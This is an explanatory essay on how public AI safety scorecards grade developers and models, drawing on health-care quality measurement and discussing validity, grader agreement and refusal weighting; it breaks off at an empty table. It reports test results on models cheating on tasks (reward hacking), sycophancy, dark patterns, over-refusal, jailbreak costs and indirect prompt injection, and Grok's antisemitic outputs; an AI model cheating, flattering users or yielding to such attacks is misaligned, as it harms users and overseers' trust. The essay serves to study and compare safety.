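# Public safety scorecards for AI developers: how they are built, how they are read and what they change

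## What AI safety scorecards are and what they are for

An AI safety scorecard is a published comparison of the safety of named AI developers or their models, using grades, scores, ranks or counts. Nonprofits, university centres and industry bodies now publish several. Governments and newspapers have published similar comparisons of hospitals, surgeons, care homes and restaurants for decades, and much of what researchers know about how scorecards work comes from those fields.

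The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, had seven outside experts grade nine AI companies for its *AI Safety Index* (July 2026). They used 37 indicators, such as whether a company publishes its whistleblowing policy. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, got an overall grade of C+, with a score of 2.66 on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). None of the other eight companies did better than a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral got an F.

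A reader can fairly safely conclude from the C+ that these reviewers, going by evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026, thought better of Anthropic's safety practices than of its competitors'. They graded against absolute standards and not on a curve, so the C+ also means that they did not think very well of those practices. Claude may be less likely than a rival chatbot to harm the person using it, but the grade is weak evidence for this, because only four of the 37 indicators are scores that models obtained on standard tests. The grade also covers very different things. Anthropic got a B+ for information sharing and a D+ for "existential safety", the domain that deals with a company's plans for keeping highly advanced AI under control.

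### Developer, model and product

Much of the difficulty lies in identifying whether a grade applies to a developer, a model or a deployed product. A developer is a company that trains AI models and decides whether and how to release them. A model is a particular version of a trained system, and most developers offer several. A deployed product is what a person uses, and it combines a model with standing instructions, filters, monitoring and an interface. A company other than the developer has often put it together.

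Models from one developer can differ so much that no single grade would describe them all. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, reproduces a test of factual reliability in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a hallucination rate of 61% and its Claude 4.5 Haiku a rate of 26%. A lower rate means that the model more often answered correctly or expressed uncertainty.

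The step from model to product matters as well. MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs a benchmark called AILuminate, which is a fixed set of test prompts with a rule for scoring the responses. According to Stanford HAI, Mistral Large earned a "very good" when MLCommons tested it behind external guardrails, and so did two of Anthropic's models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The parent models of all three got only a "good". So Mistral, which came last of nine in the July index with a score of 0.33, also has a model with the second-highest of five possible ratings on a safety test. The two results are compatible. One concerns mainly a company's plans, disclosures and governance in mid-2026, and the other concerns how an older model responded to test prompts from behind a filter. (Tests disagree among themselves too: one of the recommendations to Mistral in the index is to improve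 its weak benchmark performance.)

Products also change faster than anyone regrades them, so a grade can describe a version that users no longer have. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok, which runs inside the social network X, produced antisemitic messages and praised Hitler shortly after a system update relaxed its safety filters.

In *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*, the trade publication eWeek sensibly calls the index more useful as a "vendor-governance benchmark" than as a product ranking. A company grade is still useful to buyers, because someone who signs a contract for several years will receive models that do not exist yet, and the vendor's governance may be the best available guide to those models.

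### Structure, process and outcome

Health researchers faced a similar problem much earlier. Most still use a scheme from a 1966 essay by the physician Avedis Donabedian, which the *Milbank Quarterly* later reprinted as Donabedian (2005), *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care*. It sorts evidence of quality by the point in the chain of care it comes from.

Structure is the setting of care, including buildings, equipment, staff qualifications and how the institution is run. These facts are concrete and fairly easy to get, but relying on them assumes that good arrangements lead to good care, and Donabedian warned that this link is often not well established. Process is the care itself, for example whether a doctor took a proper history and had grounds for operating. Outcome is the patient's recovery, function and survival. Donabedian regarded outcomes as the ultimate test of quality but advised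 using them cautiously, because many things besides medical care affect them, they may take decades to appear, and a bad outcome does not show where the fault lay.

Others have since applied the scheme outside clinical care. *Whatever can go wrong, need not go wrong*, for example, applies it to the conduct of epidemiological research. The scheme is also a reasonable way to group AI scorecards.

Practice scorecards compare what companies commit to, what they disclose and what reviewers judge them to do. Most of their evidence is about structure, such as a whistleblowing policy, and some is about process, such as testing a new model for dangerous capabilities before release. The July 2026 index is a practice scorecard, although it includes some test results and an indicator on safety incidents. The Foundation Model Transparency Index is another, and its scores reflect how much each developer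 discloses about building, testing and monitoring its models.

Behaviour scorecards compare how models respond in standard tests. *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, from the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, describes a Risk Index that ranks models by their average result on six tests for high-risk behaviour. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, ranks four models by how well their safeguards hold up against people trying to extract dangerous help. These scorecards fit the medical scheme less neatly. They are closest to process measures, since the tester watches the model at work, but no real user is involved. Donabedian distinguished the care that providers actually give from their capacity to give it, which an assessor might probe with hypothetical test situations. Behaviour scorecards measure capacity in that sense. For the developer, a model's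 behaviour is also a result of training and safeguards, and Donabedian allowed for this by treating means and ends as links in one chain.

Outcome records compare harms or incidents that occurred. They come closest to what most people want to know, but they share the weaknesses of medical outcome measures, because an incident depends on who used a system and for what, as well as on how the developer built it. Graders also cannot wait for a catastrophe before assessing how companies handle the gravest risks, so for those risks they have only evidence about structure, process and capacity.

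The table lists the main AI examples. The details of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, HELM Safety, AILuminate and the two incident collections come from Stanford HAI.

| Scorecard | Publisher | Family | Unit graded | Evidence used | Latest edition or data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | Future of Life Institute | Practice, with some test and incident items | Nine developers | Public documents and a company survey, graded by seven reviewers | Summer 2026 (July 2026) |
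| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models | Practice (disclosure only) | Thirteen developers | What each developer discloses | December 2025 |
| HELM Safety | Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models | Behaviour | Models | Mean score on a set of benchmarks | Running leaderboard, 2026 results |
| AILuminate | MLCommons | Behaviour | Models, with or without external guardrails | Responses to prompts in 12 hazard categories | Version 1.0, 2025 results |
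| Risk Index | Center for AI Safety | Behaviour | Models | Average of six tests, 0 to 100, lower is safer | Online dashboard |
| AI Security Leaderboard | FAR.AI | Behaviour | Four models with their safeguards | Automated attempts to get past the safeguards | Version 1.0 (July 2026) |
| AI Incident Database | Open repository with human editors | Outcome | Incidents | Submitted reports that editors check | 362 incidents in 2025 |
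| AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | OECD | Outcome | Incidents | Automated collection from news in many languages | Monthly counts to January 2026 |

The last two are more like source data for outcome records than finished records. Their totals cover AI systems of every kind, so anyone comparing developers has to sort the incidents by company first.

### Validity and reliability

How much confidence any of these results deserves depends on its reliability and validity. Reliability is the extent to which a score would stay the same with other graders, other tests or another period. Validity is how well the score supports the conclusion a reader draws from it.

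Suppose a publisher ranked developers by the number of pages in their safety policies. The ranking would be highly reliable, because two clerks counting separately would get the same totals. But it would have almost no validity as a guide to safety, because a long policy can require less than a short one. Now suppose the publisher asked one expert per company to read the policy and judge how well it would work. That is a much better question, but a second set of experts might well give different grades, in which case readers couldn't tell how much of a C+ was due to the company and how much to the expert.

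Medical studies give an idea of the size of the problem. In one that Donabedian reviews, two judges sorted hospital cases into only two classes, optimal care and less than optimal. They agreed on 78% of the cases, and on 92% after reviewing their disagreements. In another, one assessor regularly gave lower marks than a second assessor gave the same cases, but either one's marks alone would have put the hospitals in the same order. This suggests that ranks can depend less on the assessor than grades do, so a harsher panel might have given Anthropic a D+ and still placed it first.

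Detailed instructions make graders agree more, but they can also make the grades less valid, as the page count shows. Researchers in Donabedian's review raised the same problem in medical care, objecting that rigid criteria forced different kinds of cases into one frame. Donabedian considered it an open question how much reliability assessors were gaining by giving up validity.

Written records are a further threat to validity, because an assessor who works from a hospital's files may end up grading the files. In one hospital, the pathologist had reported an abnormality of the womb in 60 to 65% of the tissue samples from one common procedure, but a re-examination put the true figure between 5 and 8%. Even consistent grading from those reports would have been wrong. Practice scorecards for AI have the same weakness. Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities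 grow* (2026) that the July 2026 grades rest largely on public policies, research and company disclosures. A low grade can therefore mean either poor practice or just a thin record of it. Donabedian pointed out that keeping records is part of good practice as well as assessors' evidence about the rest of it, which makes the two roles hard to separate. Openness is arguably part of safety for AI developers too, and the index includes answering the institute's own survey as one of its 37 indicators.

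A grade's validity depends on the conclusion drawn from it. The C+ may be quite good evidence that Anthropic discloses more than Mistral does. To conclude that fewer people are harmed, a reader has to assume that the disclosed policies govern what staff do, that what staff do makes the models behave better, and that better behaviour in tests carries over to real use. Each assumption needs its own evidence, and the inference weakens with each one that lacks it. Hospital accreditation is a discouraging precedent. Hospitals earned it mainly by meeting a long list of organisational standards, and in New York City it did not appear, by itself, to be related to the quality of care. Medicine has clinical trials to show which treatments work, but there seems to be much less evidence linking a developer's policies to reduced harm.

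### How publication might improve safety

Even a valid and reliable scorecard changes nothing unless somebody acts on it. *Connections between quality measurement and improvement* (Berwick, James and Coye, 2003) distinguishes two ways this could happen in health care.

They called one of them selection. Patients, employers or insurers use the published results to choose better providers, so average quality can rise even if no provider improves. Suppose two chatbots have equal use, and one causes two harms per million conversations and the other six. The average is four. If three quarters of all conversations move to the safer one, the average falls to three, although neither chatbot has changed. For buyers to switch, they must see the results, understand them, care about them and have an alternative. The results must also cover what they are buying, which is usually a product and not a developer.

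The other route is for providers to improve their own work. A hospital or AI developer learns from the results where it falls short and corrects the problem, out of professional pride, fear for its reputation or fear of losing customers. This last motive links the two routes, since a credible threat of selection gives providers a reason to change. A scorecard meant to prompt improvement needs more detail than the single grade a buyer can use, because an engineer or compliance officer has to know which indicator was low and why.

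Berwick and colleagues concluded that neither route worked reliably in the health care of their day, and that better measurement alone would not fix this. They argued that the people who could have chosen among providers lacked the skill, knowledge and motivation to use the data, and that health care organisations lacked the capacity to lead change. Their paper was a conceptual discussion rather than a trial, and AI buyers may be better equipped, particularly large companies with procurement departments.

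The publishers of AI scorecards mostly want to change how developers behave. The Future of Life Institute argues that competition may reward profits over safety, and that making practices visible and comparable creates "reputational pressure" to meet higher standards. It also wants to help policymakers and the public tell real safety measures from empty commitments. Each company in its index gets its own recommendations, which the institute presents on its website as ways to improve "future scores with relatively modest effort". The validity question, whether a better score means a safer company, becomes more pressing once companies try to score well on the indicators. FAR.AI wants its leaderboard to make developers accountable, and it proposes that governments make its minimum standard for safeguards a condition of public purchasing.

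Selection protects people who are trying to avoid harm, but in AI it has a limit with no close parallel in the choice of a hospital. People who want help with a weapon or a cyberattack also choose among models, and FAR.AI expects that someone refused by one model will try others. Even if every hospital, bank and school moved to the best-defended model, that person could still use the weakest one. A scorecard can help against this kind of misuse only if the developers at the bottom of the ranking strengthen their safeguards, either by choice or because a government makes them.

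## Grading companies on documents, surveys and expert judgement

The meaning of a practice scorecard's grade depends on how its publisher turns documents and answers into a score, and three recent projects have done this in quite different ways.

The broadest of these scorecards is the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index. SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management, published a narrower study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). It covers what twelve companies had committed to in their safety frameworks, which are policies describing how a developer will identify catastrophic risks from its models and keep those risks within acceptable limits. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked 16 companies against eight promises they made to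 the US government in 2023 (2024 for Apple).

| | Future of Life Institute | Stelling and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 9 | 12 | 16 |
| Items | 37 indicators in six domains | 65 weighted criteria in four dimensions | 30 indicators under eight commitments |
| Evidence | Public sources, including journalism, and a company survey, to 3 June 2026 | The text of each framework | Documents that the companies themselves released, to the end of 2024 |
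| Scale | A letter grade for each domain | 0 to 100% for each criterion | 0 or 1 for each indicator |
| Scorers | Seven outside experts, each grading domains in their field | One researcher for each criterion, then two reviewers | Two authors separately, then all four together |
| Best and worst | C+ and F | 34% and 8% | 83.3% and 13.3% |

### Deciding what to look for

Wang and colleagues stayed closest to the companies' own words. They split the eight commitments into 30 verbatim excerpts and treated each as a yes-or-no question. The seventh commitment, for example, became four questions about whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances AI safety research, advances privacy, and protects children. Because "empower" is still vague, they required a company to name such a team and document that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks, a test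 that only Google and Inflection passed.

Each company signed the document used as the standard, so none can object that an outsider chose it. But the scorers also inherited the document's flaws. It was three pages long and did not specify what would count as keeping a promise.

Stelling and colleagues derived their criteria from a scheme that adapts risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power to advanced AI. One criterion is whether a framework states the maximum risk the company will accept, for instance as a number of deaths from chemical or biological weapons. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining such limits. The researchers describe their benchmark as aspirational and defend it by arguing that regulators and investors may expect the same assurance from AI companies as from other high-risk industries.

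Anthropic's leading score of 34% is measured against an ideal that no company has yet met. To show what is achievable now, Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling" by taking the highest score that any company got on each criterion and combining these scores using the usual weights. The result was 54%, three times the median of 18%. Anthropic had the best governance score, 49%, but the ceiling for governance was 75%, because other companies did better on some of the criteria. The peer ceiling is a fair answer to the objection that the criteria ask for the impossible, but only up to 54%, because no company has made the commitments that would earn the other 46 points. The researchers also say that closing the gap would make people safer only if better frameworks are associated with lower risk, which they assume rather than test.

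The Future of Life Institute kept 35 indicators from the previous edition of its scorecard, so that readers can follow a company over time, and added two, on safety incidents and military use. It used SaferAI's indicators for its safety frameworks domain and drew on SaferAI's evidence, but the institute's own reviewers did the grading. Both projects ranked Anthropic first and OpenAI second on frameworks. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks because they shared indicators and evidence.

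### Choosing the evidence

The institute uses the widest range of sources. Its staff collect research papers, policies, interviews with executives, test results, news reports and system cards, which are the documents developers publish about a model's abilities and limits. They also send each company a survey, which in 2026 had 35 questions, 16 of them on whistleblowing. They then give the reviewers grading sheets that set out the evidence on every company under each indicator.

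Wang and colleagues accepted only what companies had deliberately released, and excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They argue that this rule is fairer to the companies, which control their own scores by choosing what to publish. They first read each company's main documents, then ran an AI search tool for all 480 combinations of company and indicator and checked the documents it found.

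Stelling and colleagues went further and read only the frameworks. SaferAI's first version of the study, in 2024, covered all public documents, but the researchers came to think that this favoured large companies, which publish more. They also struggled to tell a standing practice from a single experiment. In 2022, for example, Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming, in which people attacked its model to find problems without working from a fixed list. If the framework did not mention the practice, the researchers could not know whether Anthropic still did it.

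The choice of evidence can change the ranking. Stelling and colleagues scored Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%, while AI Lab Watch, another scorecard, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. They attribute such differences to their focus on explicit commitments, since other assessments also count safety research and model cards. Meta had made more explicit commitments on modelling risks and on monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind had relied more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Their ranking is probably the better guide to which company has made firmer commitments, but a poor guide to which does more safety work.

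### From evidence to score

Wang and colleagues admit that a yes-or-no score leaves out useful information. They chose it because a narrow question with two possible answers leaves less room for opinion, and because anyone who dislikes the result can recombine the 480 scores, which they published with reasons and sources. Scoring still required judgement, and the scorers disagreed with one another and kept developing their criteria as they worked.

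Stelling and colleagues used seven scoring levels: 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100%. The steps are smaller at the ends because the researchers wanted to distinguish a company that never mentions a subject from one that barely mentions it. Firm language such as "we will" scores higher than soft language such as "we may consider". For every score, they published the relevant quotation, their reasoning and a suggestion for improvement, for a total of 780 entries.

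Each of the institute's reviewers reads all the evidence in a domain and gives each company one letter grade, without scoring individual indicators. The grading sheets set no weights, so reviewers decide how much each indicator should matter. The institute wants experts to be free to emphasise what they consider most critical, but acknowledges a tension between this freedom and consistency across reviewers. The method also makes it hard to see what produced a grade. For example, Anthropic got a B- for current harms, a domain that covers test results, privacy, incidents and military work. Reviewers criticised its military engagements, but nobody outside the panel can tell how much this lowered the grade.

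Discretion lets reviewers notice when one fact undermines another. The index has separate indicators for how public a company's whistleblowing policy is, how good the policy is and how the company has treated people who spoke up. Meta's policy did reasonably well on quality, but reviewers marked the company down because it was actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which bars a person from criticising the company. A checklist that only added up points would still have credited Meta for the policy.

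### When silence counts as absence

In the study by Wang and colleagues, a company could get a zero for saying nothing about a practice or for describing it too vaguely. Adobe reported that it red-teams its image generator, Firefly, but did not make clear which risks it covers, so it got no point for internal red-teaming. Anthropic lost a point over its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy. It had described access-management tools in its policy but had not specifically stated that it used them to restrict access to the weights.

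Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. Wang and colleagues accept that a company may have kept the others without leaving public evidence. They still think it appropriate to judge companies by what they disclose, because the promises were public and prominent and the companies had spoken in favour of transparency. They concede that complete openness about how model weights are protected could weaken security. But at least one company had met each of the three indicators on model weights, which they take as a sign that others could disclose more.

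Wang and colleagues give the average score for this commitment as 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in the body of the paper. The difference comes from inconsistent scoring of Palantir, a data-analytics firm. They list it in the text among eleven companies with zero but show it with full marks in their score tables. The average is 17% if Palantir gets no points and 22.9% if it gets all three. Either way, most of the 16 companies scored zero.

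The Future of Life Institute tries to reduce the problem by surveying companies directly. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), published when the institute released the previous edition of its scorecard, called the participation of five leading companies in the survey "a win for transparency". Five of the nine companies graded in 2026 also answered, although xAI, which had answered before, did not. The five that answered took the top five places.

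There are at least two possible explanations for this. Companies with good practices may be more willing to describe them, or describing them may help earn the grade. Both are probably true to some extent. A company that ignores the survey loses credit on the indicator for answering it and leaves reviewers with less evidence on other indicators. Z.ai answered and finished fifth with 0.88, while Alibaba Cloud did not answer and finished sixth with 0.87, a gap small enough that the survey could easily have decided the order.

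Reviewers also disagreed about how to interpret a lack of information. In the governance domain, where DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral all got an F, some reviewers found little to evaluate for these companies, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there.

A lack of published commitments may also mean something different for companies in China. Chinese rules already require them to file details of their algorithms and to carry out security assessments before deployment, so they may have less reason to publish voluntary commitments. The institute gives its reviewers a summary of these rules with each domain and lets them decide how much allowance to make.

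Stelling and colleagues score only companies that have published a framework. This avoids grading companies that disclose nothing, but it distorts the comparison in a different way. Cohere published a framework and came last, with 8%. Mistral had promised one at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024 but had not published it, so it has no score. Someone who saw only the ranking might think worse of Cohere than of Mistral, although Cohere had at least given outsiders something to criticise.

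The argument for using disclosure as a stand-in for safety is that a company with good practices can usually describe them easily and gains by doing so, which makes silence suspicious. This works well for bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who report flaws. A bounty is of little use if nobody knows about it, so the eight companies that scored zero on the White House commitment to outside reporting probably did have weak programmes or none. The argument works badly for programmes to detect disloyal staff, which a company may have good security reasons not to describe, and it fails for a company that does not care about its grade. A zero can therefore be decent evidence on one indicator and almost worthless on another, even though the company loses the same number of points for both.

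### Credit for promises and for paperwork

What a company publishes can make it look better than it is, as well as worse. xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results, then released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. A draft of the framework set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but the final version, released in August 2025, did not. Grok 4's results on cyber tests exceeded the draft's thresholds. Stelling and colleagues report all this, but they scored frameworks rather than conduct, so the missing model card could not lower xAI's score of 16%.

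A company can also change its commitments after being scored. The 34% is Stelling and colleagues' score for version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025. Anthropic replaced that version with version 3 in February 2026, after their assessment had closed. The institute's reviewers later criticised Anthropic for weakening its commitment to pause development unilaterally, since the decision now depends on what competitors do.

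Stelling and colleagues defend taking frameworks at face value. A framework is supposed to let outsiders hold a company to account, so they think it is reasonable to mark a company down for what its framework leaves out, even if its internal practice is better. They accept that their method may overrate companies that promise a lot and do little, and underrate those that do a lot but document little. They say outsiders cannot tell these cases apart without independent audits.

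The institute has the same difficulty in a milder form, because it can use press reports to check promises against conduct. In July 2026 it concluded that stated commitments at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI were an unreliable proxy for practice. Yet its index counts some commitments as indicators, including signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and endorsing a statement on superintelligence. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral had no safety framework, but reviewers gave them some credit in that domain for signing general safety commitments, though none of the four got more than a D-.

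Even a promise that a company keeps may do little for safety. A developer can satisfy SaferAI's criteria by defining a capability threshold but setting it so high that a dangerous model falls below it, or by hiring an auditor who lacks expertise or independence. Stelling and colleagues say they assess whether a process is present, not how good it is. To judge quality, they would need internal documents and data on whether the safeguards work.

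Wang and colleagues face the same limit. All 16 companies got a point for joining a forum on safety standards because they all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Meta got the point for protecting children because it partnered with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues explain that they credited constructive steps even where a company's other behaviour contradicted them, to hold every company to the same minimum. Reviewers for the 2026 index could consider court findings, and one of them called Meta "notorious for kids' safety issues".

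Credit for membership also affects one of the main findings of the White House study. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, took the top six places and averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because membership could earn a company two points, one for sharing information with other companies and one for belonging to a forum that shares information on risks. Two points out of 30 is about 7 percentage points, so most of the 34-point gap must have another cause. Possible causes include better practice and larger budgets for documentation.

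Surveys and expert review can reveal more about external testing than a yes-or-no indicator of whether outsiders tested a model. The Future of Life Institute also asks in its survey whether the testers have financial or governance ties to the company, and its reviewers found that payments from developers limited the testers' independence. They also learned that OpenAI's external testing finished only after a period of broad internal use, too late to cover the risks of that use.

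### Points for things that do not apply

Fourteen of the 16 companies in the White House study got full marks for watermarking and provenance, the commitment to help people recognise AI-made sound and images. Only eight of them make models that produce such material. The scorers gave the other eight the full four points by default.

This has some logic, since a company that makes no images cannot break a promise to label them. But the four points make up 13.3% of the total, and they affect individual companies oddly. Apple, which makes image models, got none of the four and came last with 4 out of 30. It would have scored 8 if it had made no such models and changed nothing else. Anthropic, which makes none, got 24 points, or 80%. Leaving out the four points that did not apply gives it 20 out of 26, or 76.9%, barely ahead of Google, which makes image models and scored 76.7%.

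Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, reporting an average of 92.2% on the commitment for all companies and about 84% for the eight it applies to, which is still higher than for any other commitment. They blame the design of the commitments, which asked the same things of companies with very different businesses, and recommend that future ones be specific to a company or its role in the supply chain. They also point out that promises to secure model weights make little sense for signatories that largely do not develop models. A zero on such an item would lower their scores as arbitrarily as a default point raises them.

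Graders could instead drop inapplicable items and divide by the number that remain, as in the calculation for Anthropic above. This is probably fairer, but companies are then no longer all graded on the same items. Each item also has a larger effect on the score of a company with few relevant items.

### How far two graders agree

In the White House study, two authors scored every item separately before comparing their answers, so readers can estimate how much the scores depended on the scorer. The two agreed on 363 of the 480 items (75.6%), close to the 78% agreement in the hospital study that Donabedian reviewed.

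This level of agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because two people will agree on many yes-or-no questions by chance. All 16 companies passed the item on reporting what their models can do, so two scorers who ticked that box every time without reading anything would have agreed perfectly on that item.

Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for luck. It takes the amount by which agreement exceeds what chance would produce, and divides it by the largest amount by which it could have done so:

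kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. To estimate chance agreement, suppose that each scorer awarded points at the final average rate of 53.3%, without regard to the other. They would both say yes on 0.533 × 0.533, or 28.4%, of the items, and both say no on 0.467 × 0.467, or 21.8%. Together that makes about 50%, so:

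kappa = (0.756 − 0.502) ÷ (1 − 0.502) ≈ 0.51

The scorers therefore achieved about half of the possible agreement beyond chance. Wang and colleagues call the 75.6% "substantial agreement", which seems a little generous. The estimate assumes that both scorers initially awarded 53.3% of the points, but that is the rate after the authors settled their disagreements, and the two scorers may have started from different rates. If both had initially awarded 70%, for example, chance agreement would have been 58% and kappa about 0.42.

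The scorers disagreed on 117 items, or about seven per company. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft finished with 25, 24, 23 and 22 points, so another pair of scorers might well have ranked them differently. But disagreement on this scale could hardly have closed the gap between OpenAI and Apple, which scored 4.

The published scores should be more reliable than the first ones, because all four authors discussed each disagreement before settling it. The size of the improvement is unknown, because four colleagues can persuade each other of answers that a different four might not reach. Clearer commitments would probably help more than longer discussion, since Wang and colleagues name ambiguous wording as a core source of the disagreement.

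Stelling and colleagues had one researcher score three of the four dimensions and another score governance, then had two more review all the scores for consistency. The review probably caught mistakes, but reviewers who can already see a score may be inclined to keep it, and the procedure does not measure how often researchers scoring independently would agree. The researchers acknowledge that the line between "partially addressed" (25%) and "moderately addressed" (50%) is not always sharp. On a criterion of average weight, moving between these levels changes the total by about 0.4 percentage points. Three such changes could be enough to reverse Anthropic's lead over OpenAI (34% to 33%) or Meta's over Google DeepMind. Readers can check the reasoning behind each score and recalculate the totals. The Future of Life Institute has several experts on its panel but keeps their individual grades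 confidential, so readers of its index cannot make a similar check.

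## Ranking models by how they behave in tests

Behaviour scorecards depend much less on what a company chooses to publish, because a tester can put the same requests to every model. The tester judges each response and turns the judgements into a rate or a cost. But the ranking can change with the tester's choice of what to ask, how to access the model or what to count as a failure.

Developers also test their own models, but their results are hard to compare. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary on Google's safety report for that model, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Google compared Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and with Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, so that Argon always scored better. OpenAI and Anthropic took a better approach in 2025 by running their internal safety tests on each other's released models, but this covered only two companies. Outside evaluators now cover many more,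 although some have commercial ties to the developers they rank.

### From responses to scores

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched a Safety Index on 1 December 2026. According to Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index combines four public tests with one of the company's own, which checks whether refusals hold when a user tries common ways around them. For each type of harm there are harmful requests, which a model should refuse, and harmless ones, which it should answer. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and the compliance rate is the share of harmless requests that it answers. The index takes a mean of the two that gives refusal more weight. The simplest formula of this kind is:

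score = w × refusal rate + (1 − w) × compliance rate

where w, the weight on refusal, is more than 0.5.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI security company Gray Swan, reports results separately for each of 17 benchmarks. Its two tests of safeguards against chemical and biological misuse measure the chance that a single attempt gets past the safeguards. For chemical weapons, that chance was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Another test covers reward hacking, which means cheating to get a good score without doing the task properly. The result is the share of runs in which the model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

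A rate per attempt can make a model look safer than it would be against a persistent attacker. If every attempt had the same chance p of success and the attempts were independent, then:

chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An attacker who tries ten times would have a 13% chance of succeeding at least once against Astra and a 44% chance against Neon. These figures are only a rough guide because they assume that attempts are independent. In practice, an attacker can learn from failures and a provider can close the account.

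FAR.AI's leaderboard accounts for persistent attackers by estimating what they would spend to find a "universal jailbreak", an attack that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as biology or cybersecurity. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), the organisation's press release, reports estimates of about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates the cost for each at above $14,200.

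In its simplest form, the cost of finding a jailbreak is the price of trying one attack divided by the chance that it works. FAR.AI tried 1,000 randomly assembled attacks on each model and found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok and 18 for Gemini. If the published costs came from this search alone, each try would have cost about $4 on Grok and $5 on Gemini. A model that costs more per query would therefore look somewhat more secure even if its safeguards were no better.

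The $14,200 figure is a lower bound, so it can't show which of the two leading models is harder to break. Finding no successes in 1,000 random tries is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. The random search also understates what a skilled attacker could do. When experts guided the attacks, FAR.AI found 231 universal jailbreaks on Gemini in 500 tries. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says that a model with no known universal jailbreak "is not certified secure".

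The table gives the best and worst results that the publishers or the press reported. The prompt injection figures and the worst reward hacking figure come from Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. Indirect prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that a model reads while working, such as an email or a web page.

| Test | Measure | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
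| Gray Swan, reward hacking | Runs in which the model cheated | GPT-6.2 Astra, 0.8% | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 62.8% |
| Gray Swan, indirect prompt injection | Attacks that succeeded | Gemini 4 Argon, 2.3% | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, 94.3% |
| Gray Swan, public contest in November 2026 | Attempts that succeeded | GPT-6.1 Terra, 0.3% | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, 11.4% |
| FAR.AI, safeguards | Cost of finding a universal jailbreak | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, above $14,200 | Grok 4.5, $58 |

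### Which harms count

Artificial Analysis limits its index to harms that almost everyone condemns, such as help with weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking and child abuse. It leaves out bias, manipulation and ideological preference, where the right response is a matter of judgement, and data privacy, where the right response depends heavily on context. Scale AI's earlier ranking, *Adversarial Robustness*, also covered only harms that nearly all developers would want to prevent, and it ranked models only on the more serious violations.

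A narrow list makes it hard for a developer with a low score to reply that it has different values. But the omitted harms may matter more to an ordinary user, who is much more likely to meet a manipulative chatbot than to ask for help making a nerve agent. Gray Swan does test for some of the omitted harms. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen got 30.7% for dark patterns (designs that steer people against their own interests) and 17.0% for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Neither result would affect its place in the Artificial Analysis index, which leaves both subjects for later versions.

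The choice of safety areas also determines how far apart the models appear. Contreras (2025), in *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models*, tested ten areas and found average scores from 52.4% to 86.2%. Models generally did well in established areas such as misinformation. A ranking based only on those areas would show smaller gaps between models, so small differences in the choice of prompts could decide their order.

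### The weight on refusal

If a ranking counted only refusals of harmful requests, a model that refused everything would come first. FORTRESS, one of the tests that Artificial Analysis adapted for its index, pairs each harmful prompt with a harmless version to prevent this. Scale AI's *Fortress* ranks models by their average risk score and shows the over-refusal score beside it, leaving readers to weigh the two.

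Combining safety and helpfulness into one number requires choosing a weight for each. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) reported results for four older models that show how much the combined number can depend on those weights. In the table below, safety is 100 minus a model's risk score, and helpfulness is 100 minus its over-refusal score. Safety here only approximates a refusal rate, because the risk score comes from a detailed marking scheme. The last two columns apply the formula above.

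| Model | Safety | Helpfulness | Equal weights | 75% on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
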